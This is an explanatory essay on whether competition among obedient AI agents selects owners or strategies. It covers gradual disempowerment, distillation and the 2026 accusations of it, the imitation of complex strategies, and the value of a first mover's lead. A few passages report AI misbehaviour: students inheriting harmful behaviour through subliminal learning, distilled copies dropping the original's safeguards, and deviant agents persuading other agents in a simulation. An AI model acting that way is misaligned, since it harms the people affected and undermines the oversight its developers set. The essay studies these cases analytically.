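# When rivals copy winning AI agents: whether selection falls on owners or on strategies

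## What is being selected when obedient AI agents compete for their owners?

An AI agent is a program, today usually running on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. It may compare prices, place orders, negotiate, or write and run code. Firms, governments and private people use agents to act for them, often against others who do the same. Some agents do better than others, and the more successful ways of acting tend to become more common. Biologists call this kind of process selection, and they have argued for decades about what it selects. The same question arises when AI agents compete on behalf of their owners, because success may make certain owners bigger or spread certain methods among all of them.

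Suppose ten firms of equal size make kitchen appliances, and each uses an AI agent to buy its steel and motors. At one firm, an engineer rewrites the agent's instructions so that it asks for quotes late in the quarter, when suppliers are short of orders, and keeps notes on which suppliers made concessions last time. The firm's costs drop below those of the other nine.

In one future, the other nine firms never learn what the first one changed. The first firm cuts its prices, invests the savings in new factories and takes customers from the rest. Some years later it has most of the market, so its setup handles most of the industry's buying. In the other future, the setup spreads because a supplier tells the other firms about it, the engineer changes jobs, or a software vendor sells it to everybody. Within months all ten agents are asking for quotes late in the quarter. The ten firms are still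 roughly equal in size, though the first may keep some of what it earned before the others caught up.

In both futures, most agents would end up using the new setup, but the mix of owners would be very different.

### Owners, configurations and obedience

An agent's *owner* is the person, firm or state whose instructions it follows and who receives what it earns. Economists and AI researchers often call the owner the "principal". An owner's *share* is its fraction of the competing owners' total capital or influence, so each of the ten firms starts with a tenth.

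An agent's *configuration* is everything that makes it act as it does: its model's weights (the numbers set in training), instructions, tools, surrounding code, stored notes and settings. Its *strategy* is the way of acting that the configuration produces. Two firms could arrive at the same strategy, such as haggling late in the quarter, with different models and differently worded instructions.

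All ten agents are *obedient*, meaning each does what its owner intends. None has a project of its own or secretly works for a rival. Real agents fall short of this, but the assumption isolates the effect of competition. If the owners still do badly, disloyalty can't be the reason.

Even an obedient agent makes choices that its owner's instructions don't cover. An owner who asks for cheap steel hasn't said when to ask for quotes, and is probably glad to leave that to the agent. The same strategy will work whether the owner wants to spend the savings on a hospital or a yacht.

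### The dispute over loyal agents

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that even incremental improvements in AI can undermine human influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover by machines, a process they call gradual disempowerment. In their account, economies and states have served people tolerably well because they needed people to run them. Once machines do the work better or more cheaply, organisations that insist on human involvement lose ground to those that drop it. Making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop this, because the pressure comes from competition between organisations.

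This could happen on a small scale among the appliance makers. Suppose the directors of one firm read every large contract before their agent signs, while a rival lets its agent sign at once and gets better prices. No agent has disobeyed anyone, but after a few years the firms still in business are those whose directors have stopped reading contracts.

The natural reply is that the directors who stopped reading contracts only gave up a chore, and that they, or at least the shareholders, still own the firm. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the argument, gives the fullest version. People may stop earning wages, but some will still hold capital, and capable AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to humans. If they do earn wages, those wages may fall to subsistence because computing hardware is easy to add,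 and governments can tax anything above that level. Owners also don't have to accept a handicap to remain owners. They can tell their agents to make as much money as possible without ever checking in, and collect the proceeds.

The notes predict a severe concentration of wealth and power among a small number of humans. They rate *all* humans losing power, with the technical problem of alignment solved, as about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That figure is a guess, and the notes are explicitly rough.

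Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that ownership is so secure. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning aristocracy held almost all the capital, controlled politics and lived on its rents. Its position still declined, and Beren thinks the human owners of an AI economy could go the same way even if capitalism and the rule of law survive intact. The analogy is imperfect because the aristocrats' capital was land and much of the new wealth came from factories other people owned, whereas in the reply, the owners hold the new capital as well. The comparison works best if new kinds of capital keep appearing and the old owners keep failing to acquire them.

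The two sides are partly discussing different things, since the reply is about who owns the capital and the original concern is about the practices that competition forces on whoever holds it. How much each matters depends on what competition selects, and answering that requires a definition of selection.

### Three conditions for selection

The standard definition of natural selection comes from *The Units of Selection* (1970), in which the evolutionary geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). While all three hold, the population will change.

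The principles don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, and Lewontin notes that cultural inheritance would work as well as genetic inheritance. They don't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria have more nutrient broth than they can use, the one that divides faster will still become the larger part of the population. Similarly, selection would continue among the ten firms even if the market were expanding for all of them.

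Lewontin applied the principles to molecules, cells, populations and species as well as to organisms. They extend to the appliance makers in two ways.

| Condition | Met by firms | Met by configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Firms differ in costs, habits and equipment | Agents differ in model, instructions, tools and notes |
| Differences in success | Some firms expand, others shrink or close | Some configurations come to run more agents, and owners abandon others |
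| Inheritance | A firm resembles itself a year earlier, and its new branches resemble the old ones | A copy acts much like the original, and a new version keeps most of the last one |

Reproduction is the weak entry in the column for firms, because firms mostly grow and seldom produce new firms. Counting capital instead of firms avoids this problem. Each dollar a firm manages either earns more dollars, which the same people then manage in the same way, or does not.

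Researchers have already modelled selection among agent configurations. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats the successive versions of a configuration, or the deployed instances of a model family, as a lineage. Every copy follows the same policy, and selection favours the behaviour that makes the lineage grow fastest in the long run. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), users start out preferring different models and giving them different general directions, which provides the variation. Some users earn more than others. A user may then copy a random peer's choice, with a probability that rises with the gap in their earnings, and this copying provides the inheritance. The mix of choices can change without any user going bankrupt. Both models assume variation, unequal success and inheritance, so they show that configurations can undergo selection, but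 not how readily real firms copy each other. The second paper expressly leaves open how fast any actual deployment would change.

A rival can help a good agent's strategy spread even by copying it imperfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) explains that selection can work as long as heritability is positive. Heritability is the slope of the line that relates the offspring's average character to the parents'. Suppose that configurations that save ten per cent more than average produce copies that save five per cent more, and that the same proportion holds across the range. The slope is then one half. With a slope of one, the copies would keep the whole advantage on average, and with a slope of zero they would keep none of it.

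Firms and configurations can also meet the conditions at the same time, and selection may then act in opposite directions at the two levels. Lewontin's example is a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus*. Inside its cells, an abnormal particle suppresses the normal one and multiplies in its place, but a fungus left with only the abnormal kind dies. The business counterpart would be a configuration that spreads quickly because its early results look good, then ruins the firms that adopted it. We need a further test, beyond the three conditions, to work out which level explains what becomes common.

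### Replicators and interactors

Lewontin's conditions describe a whole population. A second set of terms, from the biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher David Hull, distinguishes what gets copied from what lives and dies.

Dawkins defined a *replicator* as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". Genes are the usual example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes Hull's *interactor* as an entity that deals with its environment directly and as a cohesive whole, in a way that leaves some replicators with more copies than others. Dawkins had called such entities vehicles, but Hull wanted a word for something that plays an active part.

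Suppose a gene affects how much honey a bee colony stores for the winter. The gene is a replicator. The colony survives the winter or starves as a whole, and the copies of the gene inside it share its fate, so the colony is the interactor.

In *The Firm as an Interactor*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) apply the distinction to business, arguing that habits and routines can count as replicators and that there is a case for treating firms and similarly cohesive organisations as interactors. A supermarket chain's routine for restocking shelves passes from branch to branch and from old staff to new, while the chain as a whole keeps or loses customers. Among the appliance makers, the buying agent's configuration is a replicator and the firm that uses it is the interactor, because the firm has to pay its suppliers and sell its kettles.

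A replicator can be copied by something else. Cellular machinery copies genes, and engineers, vendors and sometimes other programs copy an AI agent's configuration.

One reason for caution is the history of the "meme", which Dawkins also proposed, as a cultural replicator that passes from person to person by imitation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers have largely abandoned that approach. Critics objected, among other things, that ideas change a great deal as they spread and have no clear boundaries. A configuration is an easier case, at least when someone has the file, because it has clear boundaries and a computer can copy it perfectly. A strategy that a firm has pieced together by watching a rival is much more like a meme, so the same objections apply.

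### Growth and sideways copying

A configuration can become common because its owner grows. When the firm opens a new plant, that plant's buying agent runs on the same configuration as the old one's. In the ideal form of this business strategy, as Bengtsson and Lindkvist describe it, a company identifies the recipe behind its success and applies it repeatedly, while no other company manages to identify and imitate it. They liken such a recipe to a non-rivalrous resource, which loses no value with repeated use. The owner's tenth plant therefore gets as much from the recipe as the first did, but imitation is attractive because the recipe can work in a rival's plant too.

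*Sideways copying* is the spread of a configuration or strategy from one owner to another. Bacteria do something similar with genes. A bacterium can inherit an antibiotic resistance gene from its parent cell, but it can also pick one up from an unrelated neighbour, so resistance can spread without the neighbour's descendants taking over.

*Interactive Alignment* (2026) draws much the same contrast for AI agents. In its simulation, AI farmers each act on a short written list of principles, and farmers with more resources can make more copies of themselves, so the principles spread along with their holders' wealth. The paper contrasts this with an incident it calls the Hugging Face attack, after the platform where developers share AI models. It suggests that in this case the ideas themselves may have been copied, as agents with visible successes and access to message boards persuaded other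 agents to adopt their outlook. Those agents were deviant, so the case falls outside the assumption of obedience, but obedient agents' strategies could also spread by example if their owners noticed what worked.

What to monitor depends on which route dominates. If configurations spread mainly through their owners' growth, the thing to track is how concentrated ownership becomes. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell gives reasons to expect high concentration. Inequality from capital accumulation alone has tended to correct itself in the past, but Trammell thinks advanced AI and robotics will probably stop this from happening. Much of the new wealth is also arising in private markets open only to large, sophisticated investors.

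If sideways copying dominates, ownership figures could stay reassuring while conduct changed at every firm. A competition authority that tracked only market shares would see ten equal firms both before and after the change, but the steel suppliers would notice that all their customers now waited until the end of the quarter. Monitoring would therefore need to cover what the agents' strategies do to suppliers, customers and workers, and how much they leave for people to decide.

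## Which parts of a winning agent can a rival copy, and how good are the copies?

To copy the strategy of the leader's buying agent, a rival appliance maker might need to obtain a few pages of instructions, a piece of software, a language model, a file of notes on forty suppliers, ten years of invoices, or more computers. Some of these are files that a computer can duplicate perfectly, but others are hard to obtain or lose much of their value when another firm uses them.

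| Layer of the configuration | How a rival could get it | How exact the copy would be |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Publication, a leak, hired staff, guesswork from the agent's behaviour | Word for word from the file, rough from behaviour |
| Skill files | Shared libraries, purchase, a leak | Exact |
| Tools and code | Open release, purchase, a leak, rewriting from observation | Exact from the file; a rewrite will differ in details |
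| Model weights | Open release, rental, theft, distillation | Exact from the file, identical in use when rented, approximate when distilled |
| Stored notes | A leak, hired staff, buying the firm | Exact, but about somebody else's dealings |
| Private data | Purchase, a leak, slow collection of similar data | Exact if the rival gets it, otherwise a substitute |
| Computing power | Purchase or rental | There is nothing to copy; each owner needs its own |

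### Instructions, skills and code

An agent's standing instructions, often called its system prompt, are text that the software places in front of every task. A rival who gets the text can copy this part of the agent exactly. Some companies publish their system prompts. Anthropic posts those of its Claude apps, and xAI put those of its Grok chatbot on a public code-sharing site in May 2025.

A rival that doesn't have the agent's instructions has to infer them from what the agent does. The other appliance makers could learn from a supplier that the leader's requests arrive late in the quarter. They would probably miss an instruction that rarely takes effect, such as one to stop haggling when a supplier is close to bankruptcy.

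Skill files are portable instructions for agents. In Anthropic's version, Agent Skills, introduced in October 2025, each skill is a folder with a text file that has a name, a short description and directions for one kind of job, plus any scripts or reference documents the job needs. The agent sees only the descriptions at first and opens the full directions when a task calls for them. Anthropic published the format as an open standard that December, and OpenAI's coding agent began reading skills in the same format that month. So if a firm writes a good skill for comparing steel quotes, a rival that gets the file can use it even with an agent that runs on another company's model. The file will be identical, though the second model may follow it less well.

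Code is just as easy to duplicate, and it sometimes gets out by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic shipped a release of Claude Code, its coding agent, with a file from which outsiders could recover about half a million lines of source code. The company blamed a packaging error and said that no customer data or credentials were exposed. Developers had copies within hours. The copies contained the program around the model, including how it calls tools, manages its memory and assembles its instructions, but not the model's weights. They also lacked the changes Anthropic made to the original afterward.

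People also carry some of this between firms. In an August 2025 lawsuit, xAI alleged that an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI took confidential files about Grok. Even an employee who takes no files may remember why the team rejected earlier versions of a prompt, which is information the final version doesn't contain.

### Model weights

Most firms that use agents rent a model from a vendor, sending text to the vendor's computers and getting text back. All ten appliance makers could rent the same model tomorrow, and then its weights would give none of them an advantage over the others. Renting the same model is probably the most common form of sideways copying.

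Other developers give their weights away. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, anyone could download the weights and run the model on their own machines. Weights can also become public through leaks. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models only to approved researchers, but about a week later they were on public download sites.

A company that wants to build and sell a competing model can't get one by renting a closed model, and the owner won't sell the model file. But the company can send the closed model questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation.

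### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer first collects examples of tasks the student should learn, such as program bugs to fix or mock negotiations with a supplier. It sends each task to the teacher, stores the answers, and discards the bad ones. Bad answers are easy to find in programming because the developer can automatically run the code to check whether it works.

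Next comes training. The student reads a task and the first part of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next *token*, a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's actual choice more probable. The usual measure of error for one token is

error = −log *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. If the student gave it a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.6. If training lifts that to 0.8, the error falls to about 0.2. The developer adds up the errors over all the stored answers and keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the total.

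A company that distils its own model can use the teacher's full table of probabilities for each word, including the likely alternatives. Each table holds much more information than a single word. An outsider usually sees only the words the teacher outputs and has to compensate by collecting more text.

The developer often then trains the student by reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks itself and a score for each attempt guides further adjustments. The teacher can help by writing the tasks or grading the attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes rivals that used Claude to produce tens of thousands of unique practice tasks, and one that had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. Finally, the developer tests the student on tasks it has never seen, because a high score on the training tasks could come from memorization.

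Distillation is not suspicious in itself, and companies routinely use it to turn their large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The disputes are about whether the developer has permitted it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually*, OpenAI lets business customers distil its models on its own platform, but its terms forbid users to train their own models on its output.

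### How good the distilled copies are

An early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), found that a range of small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy. On tasks that the training answers didn't cover well, these models closed little or none of the gap between the open model they started from and ChatGPT. Human raters had at first judged many of their answers to be about as good as ChatGPT's. Models trained on one particular kind of question did improve at it. The paper concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models than from imitating ChatGPT.

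A buyer of agents could easily make the same mistake. A distilled negotiating agent might write emails that look exactly like the leading agent's but concede far too much on price.

Those students were small by today's standards, and their training answers contained little of the teacher's working. Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a student trained on those chains can learn how the teacher reached its answers. DeepSeek tried this with its own R1 in 2025, using about 800,000 examples to train smaller open models. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems. A student with 32 billion weights solved 72.6%, one with 7 billion solved 55.5%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-weight model with only reinforcement learning instead of a teacher, and it solved 47%.

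The quality of a copy depends heavily on the student model. All these models had the same teacher, but the smallest scored barely a third as high as the teacher did. DeepSeek also had complete access to R1, which a rival would not have. Mathematics is also easier to copy than many skills because answers are easy to check and bad examples are easy to discard.

Developers of closed models therefore have a good motive to hide their models' reasoning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation is likely why Google soon stopped showing users Gemini's reasoning. Several companies now show users a summary instead.

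OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, and those that had the exact reasoning outperformed those that had high-level summaries, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* discusses exact reasoning records as a particular risk in cybersecurity.

An agent trained on summaries may still be good enough for a firm that can get it cheaply. But its final score doesn't show how much it learned from the teacher unless we also know its score before training. A student that goes from 70% to 72% has learned very little, even if 72% is a respectable score. A useful measure is the share of the gap that training closes, which is the student's improvement divided by the teacher's original lead.

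### Traits that nobody meant to copy

A copy may also have traits the copier didn't want. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls. They had it continue sequences of numbers, removed anything that wasn't a plain number, and trained a student model on the result. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. A student also picked up harmful behaviour from a teacher that had been made to give harmful answers, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with sinister associations.

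The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The researchers' explanation is that copies of the same model have the same internal arrangement, so training the student to match the teacher on one subject also moves it towards the teacher on others. They proved a version of this for a single small training step. A company that distils a competitor's model into a base model of its own should therefore be fairly safe from the effect. The risk is higher for a company that downloads the same open model as everyone else and trains it on another firm's outputs.

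Researchers still dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to them. If that is correct, a copier could avoid the problem by using a different training method. But the effect appeared most reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so the paper concentrates on open models.

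A copy can also lack desired traits. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, because the copier collects examples of skill at coding or research and has no particular reason to collect refusals. Similarly, if an appliance maker trains its agent on the leader's hundred most profitable negotiations, the training data may include none of the cases in which the leader's agent sensibly walked away.

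### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said they had targeted the abilities that most set Claude apart: reasoning over long tasks, using tools and writing code. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

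EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) collects much larger figures from a second Anthropic report, published in September.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
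| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April 2026 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. Alibaba's averages about 1.6 million exchanges a day and DeepSeek's about 860,000, so the daily rates are closer than the totals. The Alibaba total is also hard to reconcile with an earlier count. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* covers a letter to the US Senate in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from April to June. Either Alibaba's traffic exceeded 120 million exchanges in July alone, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

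For scale, DeepSeek needed about 800,000 examples to turn R1 into a set of capable small models. The 150,000 exchanges listed for DeepSeek in the February report are less than a fifth of that, enough for an experiment or one narrow skill. MiniMax's 13 million are about sixteen times the 800,000. The comparison is loose, because a single agent job can take dozens of exchanges and a careful developer discards much of what it collects. Still, the two figures describe very different activities that are both called "distillation".

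OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, with the earliest activity in the first week of July. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI blamed Moonshot. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to parts of the campaign without offering hard evidence.

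In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest claim in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting in late 2024. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development work and say that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of the data.

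The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 had been public since January 2025. DeepSeek released updated versions of V3 in March and R1 in May, within the stated period but before GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out. The campaigns may still have happened, but the error makes the advisory weak evidence about which models were used to train which.

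China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) quote a ministry spokesperson as saying that the claims are groundless, that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment when it reported on the Senate letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who sees the charge as an attempt to kick away the ladder.

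The ministry mostly addressed whether distillation is legitimate, and said little about who sent what to Claude. DeepSeek has been more specific about R1. It told referees for its 2025 *Nature* paper on the model that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It conceded that R1's base model had trained on web pages, some of which will have contained AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face researcher who reviewed the paper, said he couldn't be certain, but that other groups' attempts to reproduce the method suggested it worked without OpenAI's data.

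None of the parties is neutral. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for restricting chip exports. The Chinese government has reasons to deny the campaigns. Somebody probably did collect Claude's outputs on a huge scale, since Anthropic can count its own traffic. It is less certain which companies did it, and even less certain how much it affected the finished models. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

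### What the lag between leaders and followers measures

One way to estimate the effect is to measure how far the followers lag. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capabilities, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. In October 2025 it had estimated that openly released models, from any country, lagged by about three months on average. Both figures are averages over past models, so neither measures the gap at the end of 2026. The gap may be narrow in at least one field, as Ruberry reports Anthropic's warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking.

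The lag may not be the time it takes to copy. If it is, the owner of a winning configuration has well under a year before others have something similar. Anthropic comes close to this reading when it says that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends in significant part on abilities taken from American models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of American models they distil, and that these gains could compound because AI is starting to speed up AI research. It cites MiniMax's claim that M2.7 was the company's first model to assist in its own training.

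But the measured lag depends on more than copying. Followers shorten it by reading published research, hiring experienced people and making their own discoveries, while a shortage of advanced chips lengthens it. Laboratories also often use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a lag counted from the public release misses that time. A follower can also match the leader on a well-known test while remaining well behind on work that no test covers.

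To know how much distillation shortens the lag, we would need to know how long the lag would be without it. A seven-month lag might have been eight months or eighteen. Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If the report is accurate, people inside the industry thought that distillation saved time but that a company could do without it. One rich company's choice doesn't show how much time distillation saves the others.

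### Notes, data and computing power

Any firm can use the abilities discussed so far, but other layers of an agent are specific to one firm. The leading appliance maker's agent keeps notes on its suppliers, and one of them might read, "Gives way on delivery charges if we mention next year's order." A rival that got hold of the notes could copy them exactly, but if it is a small customer whose next order isn't worth much, the supplier won't give way. The copied notes also go out of date, while the leader's agent writes new ones every week.

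An advantage from private data lasts longer. Any buyer with ten years of invoices could see which suppliers raise prices after a bad winter. A rival could buy comparable records from a data broker or pay a consultant who has worked for several manufacturers, but the information would come from other firms' orders. It could also collect its own records, which would take about as long as it took the leader. Or it could buy the leader and get everything at once, which would merge the two owners into one.

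Computing power can't be copied, because two firms can run the same file at once but can't both use the same chip at full capacity. If the leader's agent works through 500 combinations of suppliers before each order, and a rival with the identical configuration has enough computing power for only 20, the two firms will get different results from the same file. Distillation doesn't remove this limit, because training a student model also takes chips, and Anthropic argues that large-scale extraction depends on access to advanced ones. This may hardly matter among firms that buy ordinary goods, since renting more capacity costs little compared with goods such as steel, but it may matter more than any other layer among companies that build frontier models.

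### Why strategies with many interlocking parts resist imitation

A rival may fail to copy a strategy even when it can see all of it. *Imitation of Complex Strategies* (Rivkin, 2000) argues that some successful firms stay ahead, although their methods are public knowledge, because their strategies are made up of many choices that depend on one another.

The paper uses a model that biologists developed to study how genes interact. A strategy consists of *N* choices, each with two options. The firm's result is the average of the contributions of these choices, and each contribution depends on the choice itself and on *K* others. If *K* is zero, the choices are independent, and a rival is sure to reach the best combination by changing one choice at a time and keeping every change that helps. If *K* is large, changing one choice alters the value of many others. A rival using the same method then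 gets stuck, often far below the leader, on one of the many combinations that any single change would make worse.

Trying every combination isn't practical either. Twenty choices with two options each allow 1,048,576 strategies, and a firm that took one quarter to test each would need about 262,000 years.

The remaining option is to copy the leader outright, but small errors can ruin the copy. Suppose a rival copies each of twenty choices correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that the whole strategy is right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the choices don't affect each other, a copy with one error still keeps nineteen of the twenty contributions. But if each choice's contribution depends on *K* other choices, one error changes about *K* + 1 contributions, so errors do more damage when *K* is large. If every choice depends on every other, a copy that is 95% correct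 may do no better than a strategy picked at random.

The leader's habit of asking for quotes late in the quarter, for example, works because the firm has a large warehouse and can wait. Its production managers plan around uncertain delivery dates, and its accountants can release money at short notice. A rival that copies the timing but keeps only a week's stock may have to shut its assembly line.

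The 36% figure assumes that the rival gets one attempt. If it could find and fix half its errors, the figure would rise to about 60%. When choices interlock, however, the rival can't tell from bad results which one is wrong. AI agents may make the search easier than it was for the firms Rivkin had in mind, since a company can test a thousand versions of a buying agent against simulated suppliers in an afternoon. These tests help only with what the simulation includes, and it won't include real suppliers' memories of how the buyer behaved in last year's shortage.

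A rival that copies the leader's files makes no copying errors in the choices they contain. Suppose fifteen of the leader's twenty choices are in the agent's instructions, skills and code, and the other five are in its warehouse, its contracts and the habits of its staff. A rival with the files has the fifteen exactly. If it still copies each of the other five correctly 95% of the time, its chance of getting all twenty right rises from 36% to about 77%. A firm that writes down more of its business for its agents therefore exposes more of it in a single leak.

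The firm that already has the strategy also needs to copy it whenever it opens a new plant. Rivkin's sequel, *Reproducing Knowledge* (2001), concluded that the owner's advantage over imitators is greatest when a strategy is moderately complex. The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of why. Suppose the owner, who knows the original better, copies each choice correctly 99% of the time, and the rival 95%. With one choice, the difference is trivial. With twenty, the owner gets everything right 82% of the time and the rival 36%. With a hundred, the rival almost never succeeds, but the owner succeeds only 37% of the time and so struggles to reproduce its own strategy.

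Copying an agent as files changes this comparison too, because the owner's new plant and the rival's old one can run identical copies. The remaining difference is how well the agent fits each plant. The new plant probably shares the leader's accounting system, supplier contracts and approval rules, and its managers may have come from the original site. At the rival's plant, the same agent might look for stock figures in a database that doesn't exist, or wait for a manager's approval that always comes two days late.

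## How much of the gain stays with the owner who was first?

Copying a better agent takes time, and its first owner grows faster than rivals until they finish. A small calculation with the ten appliance makers, using hypothetical figures, illustrates how much this head start is worth.

Every firm starts with 100 units of capital, which gives it a 10% share. A firm earns 10% per period with the old buying agent and 20% with the new configuration, however many others use it. All firms reinvest everything they earn. One firm has the new configuration from the start and paid nothing to find it.

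### Secrecy, free copying and licensing

If nobody copies, after ten periods the first firm has 100 × 1.2¹⁰ = 619 units and each of the other nine has 100 × 1.1¹⁰ = 259. The first firm's share of the 2,954 total units is then 21.0%, and it rises to 49.5% after 25 periods.

Suppose the other nine firms copy the configuration for free after three periods. By then the first firm has 100 × 1.2³ = 172.8 units and each rival has 100 × 1.1³ = 133.1. The total is 1,370.7, so the first firm's share is 12.6%. It stays there because every firm now grows by 20% per period. The strategy's share, the fraction of all capital that the new configuration manages, jumps from 12.6% to 100% when the rivals copy it.

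The first firm could also license the configuration to all nine rivals after period 3. Suppose it can charge them 5% of their capital every period. In period 4, a rival with 133.1 units earns 26.6 and pays 6.7 in fees, so it grows by 15%. The first firm earns 34.6 on its own capital and collects 59.9 in fees. By the end of period 10, the first firm has 1,725 units, or 35.1% of the total capital.

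| After ten periods | First firm's capital | Each rival's capital | First firm's share | Strategy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody copies | 619 | 259 | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| All copy free after period 3 | 619 | 477 | 12.6% | 100% |
| All license after period 3 | 1,725 | 354 | 35.1% | 100% |

The first firm has 619 units whether or not the other nine copy for free, but free copying leaves each rival with 477 units instead of 259. This matters to an owner who has to outbid those rivals for the last factory site, though one who wants the money for a hospital could ignore it.

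Licensing does better than secrecy here because the first firm collects fees on its nine rivals' capital, which is almost seven times its own when the licences start. A fee of 10% would take the rivals' whole improvement and give the first firm a 52.5% share at period 10. With a fee below about 1.7%, it would have had a larger share by keeping the secret. Even with the 5% fee, licensing falls behind secrecy after about 46 periods, because rivals grow at 15% with a licence and only 10% without one.

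If all nine rivals take the licence, each has 354 units at period 10 instead of 259, but its share is 7.2% instead of 8.8%. If they care about share, they would do better if all of them refused. But a firm that refuses alone ends up with 259 units and a share of only 5.5%, so each has a reason to sign whatever the others do.

### The length of the lead

Under free copying, the first firm's final share depends on how long it had the configuration to itself. After a lead of *d* periods, the share is

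share = 1.2ᵈ / (1.2ᵈ + 9 × 1.1ᵈ).

The first firm's share is its growth factor divided by the combined growth factors of all ten firms. The starting capital of 100 cancels out. Each extra period of lead shrinks a rival by a twelfth relative to the first firm, so a lead of one period gives the first firm a share of 10.8%, five periods give 14.7% and ten give 21.0%.

The value of a lead therefore depends on how fast capital grows. A four-month lead brings the first firm's share to only 10.3% if a period is a year, but to 13.6% if a period is a month. Faster growth would make short leads more valuable, unless copying sped up as well.

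The example favors the first firm by assuming that the discovery was free. If the firm had to spend more than 23 of its 100 units at the start to find the configuration, three periods at 20% wouldn't bring it level with rivals who copied for free. Copying usually costs something too. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012), a research review, cites early studies by Mansfield in which imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65% of the pioneer's costs. If the nine rivals each had to pay 65% of what the first firm paid, the first firm could spend about 37 units on the discovery before being first became a disadvantage.

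### One discovery after another

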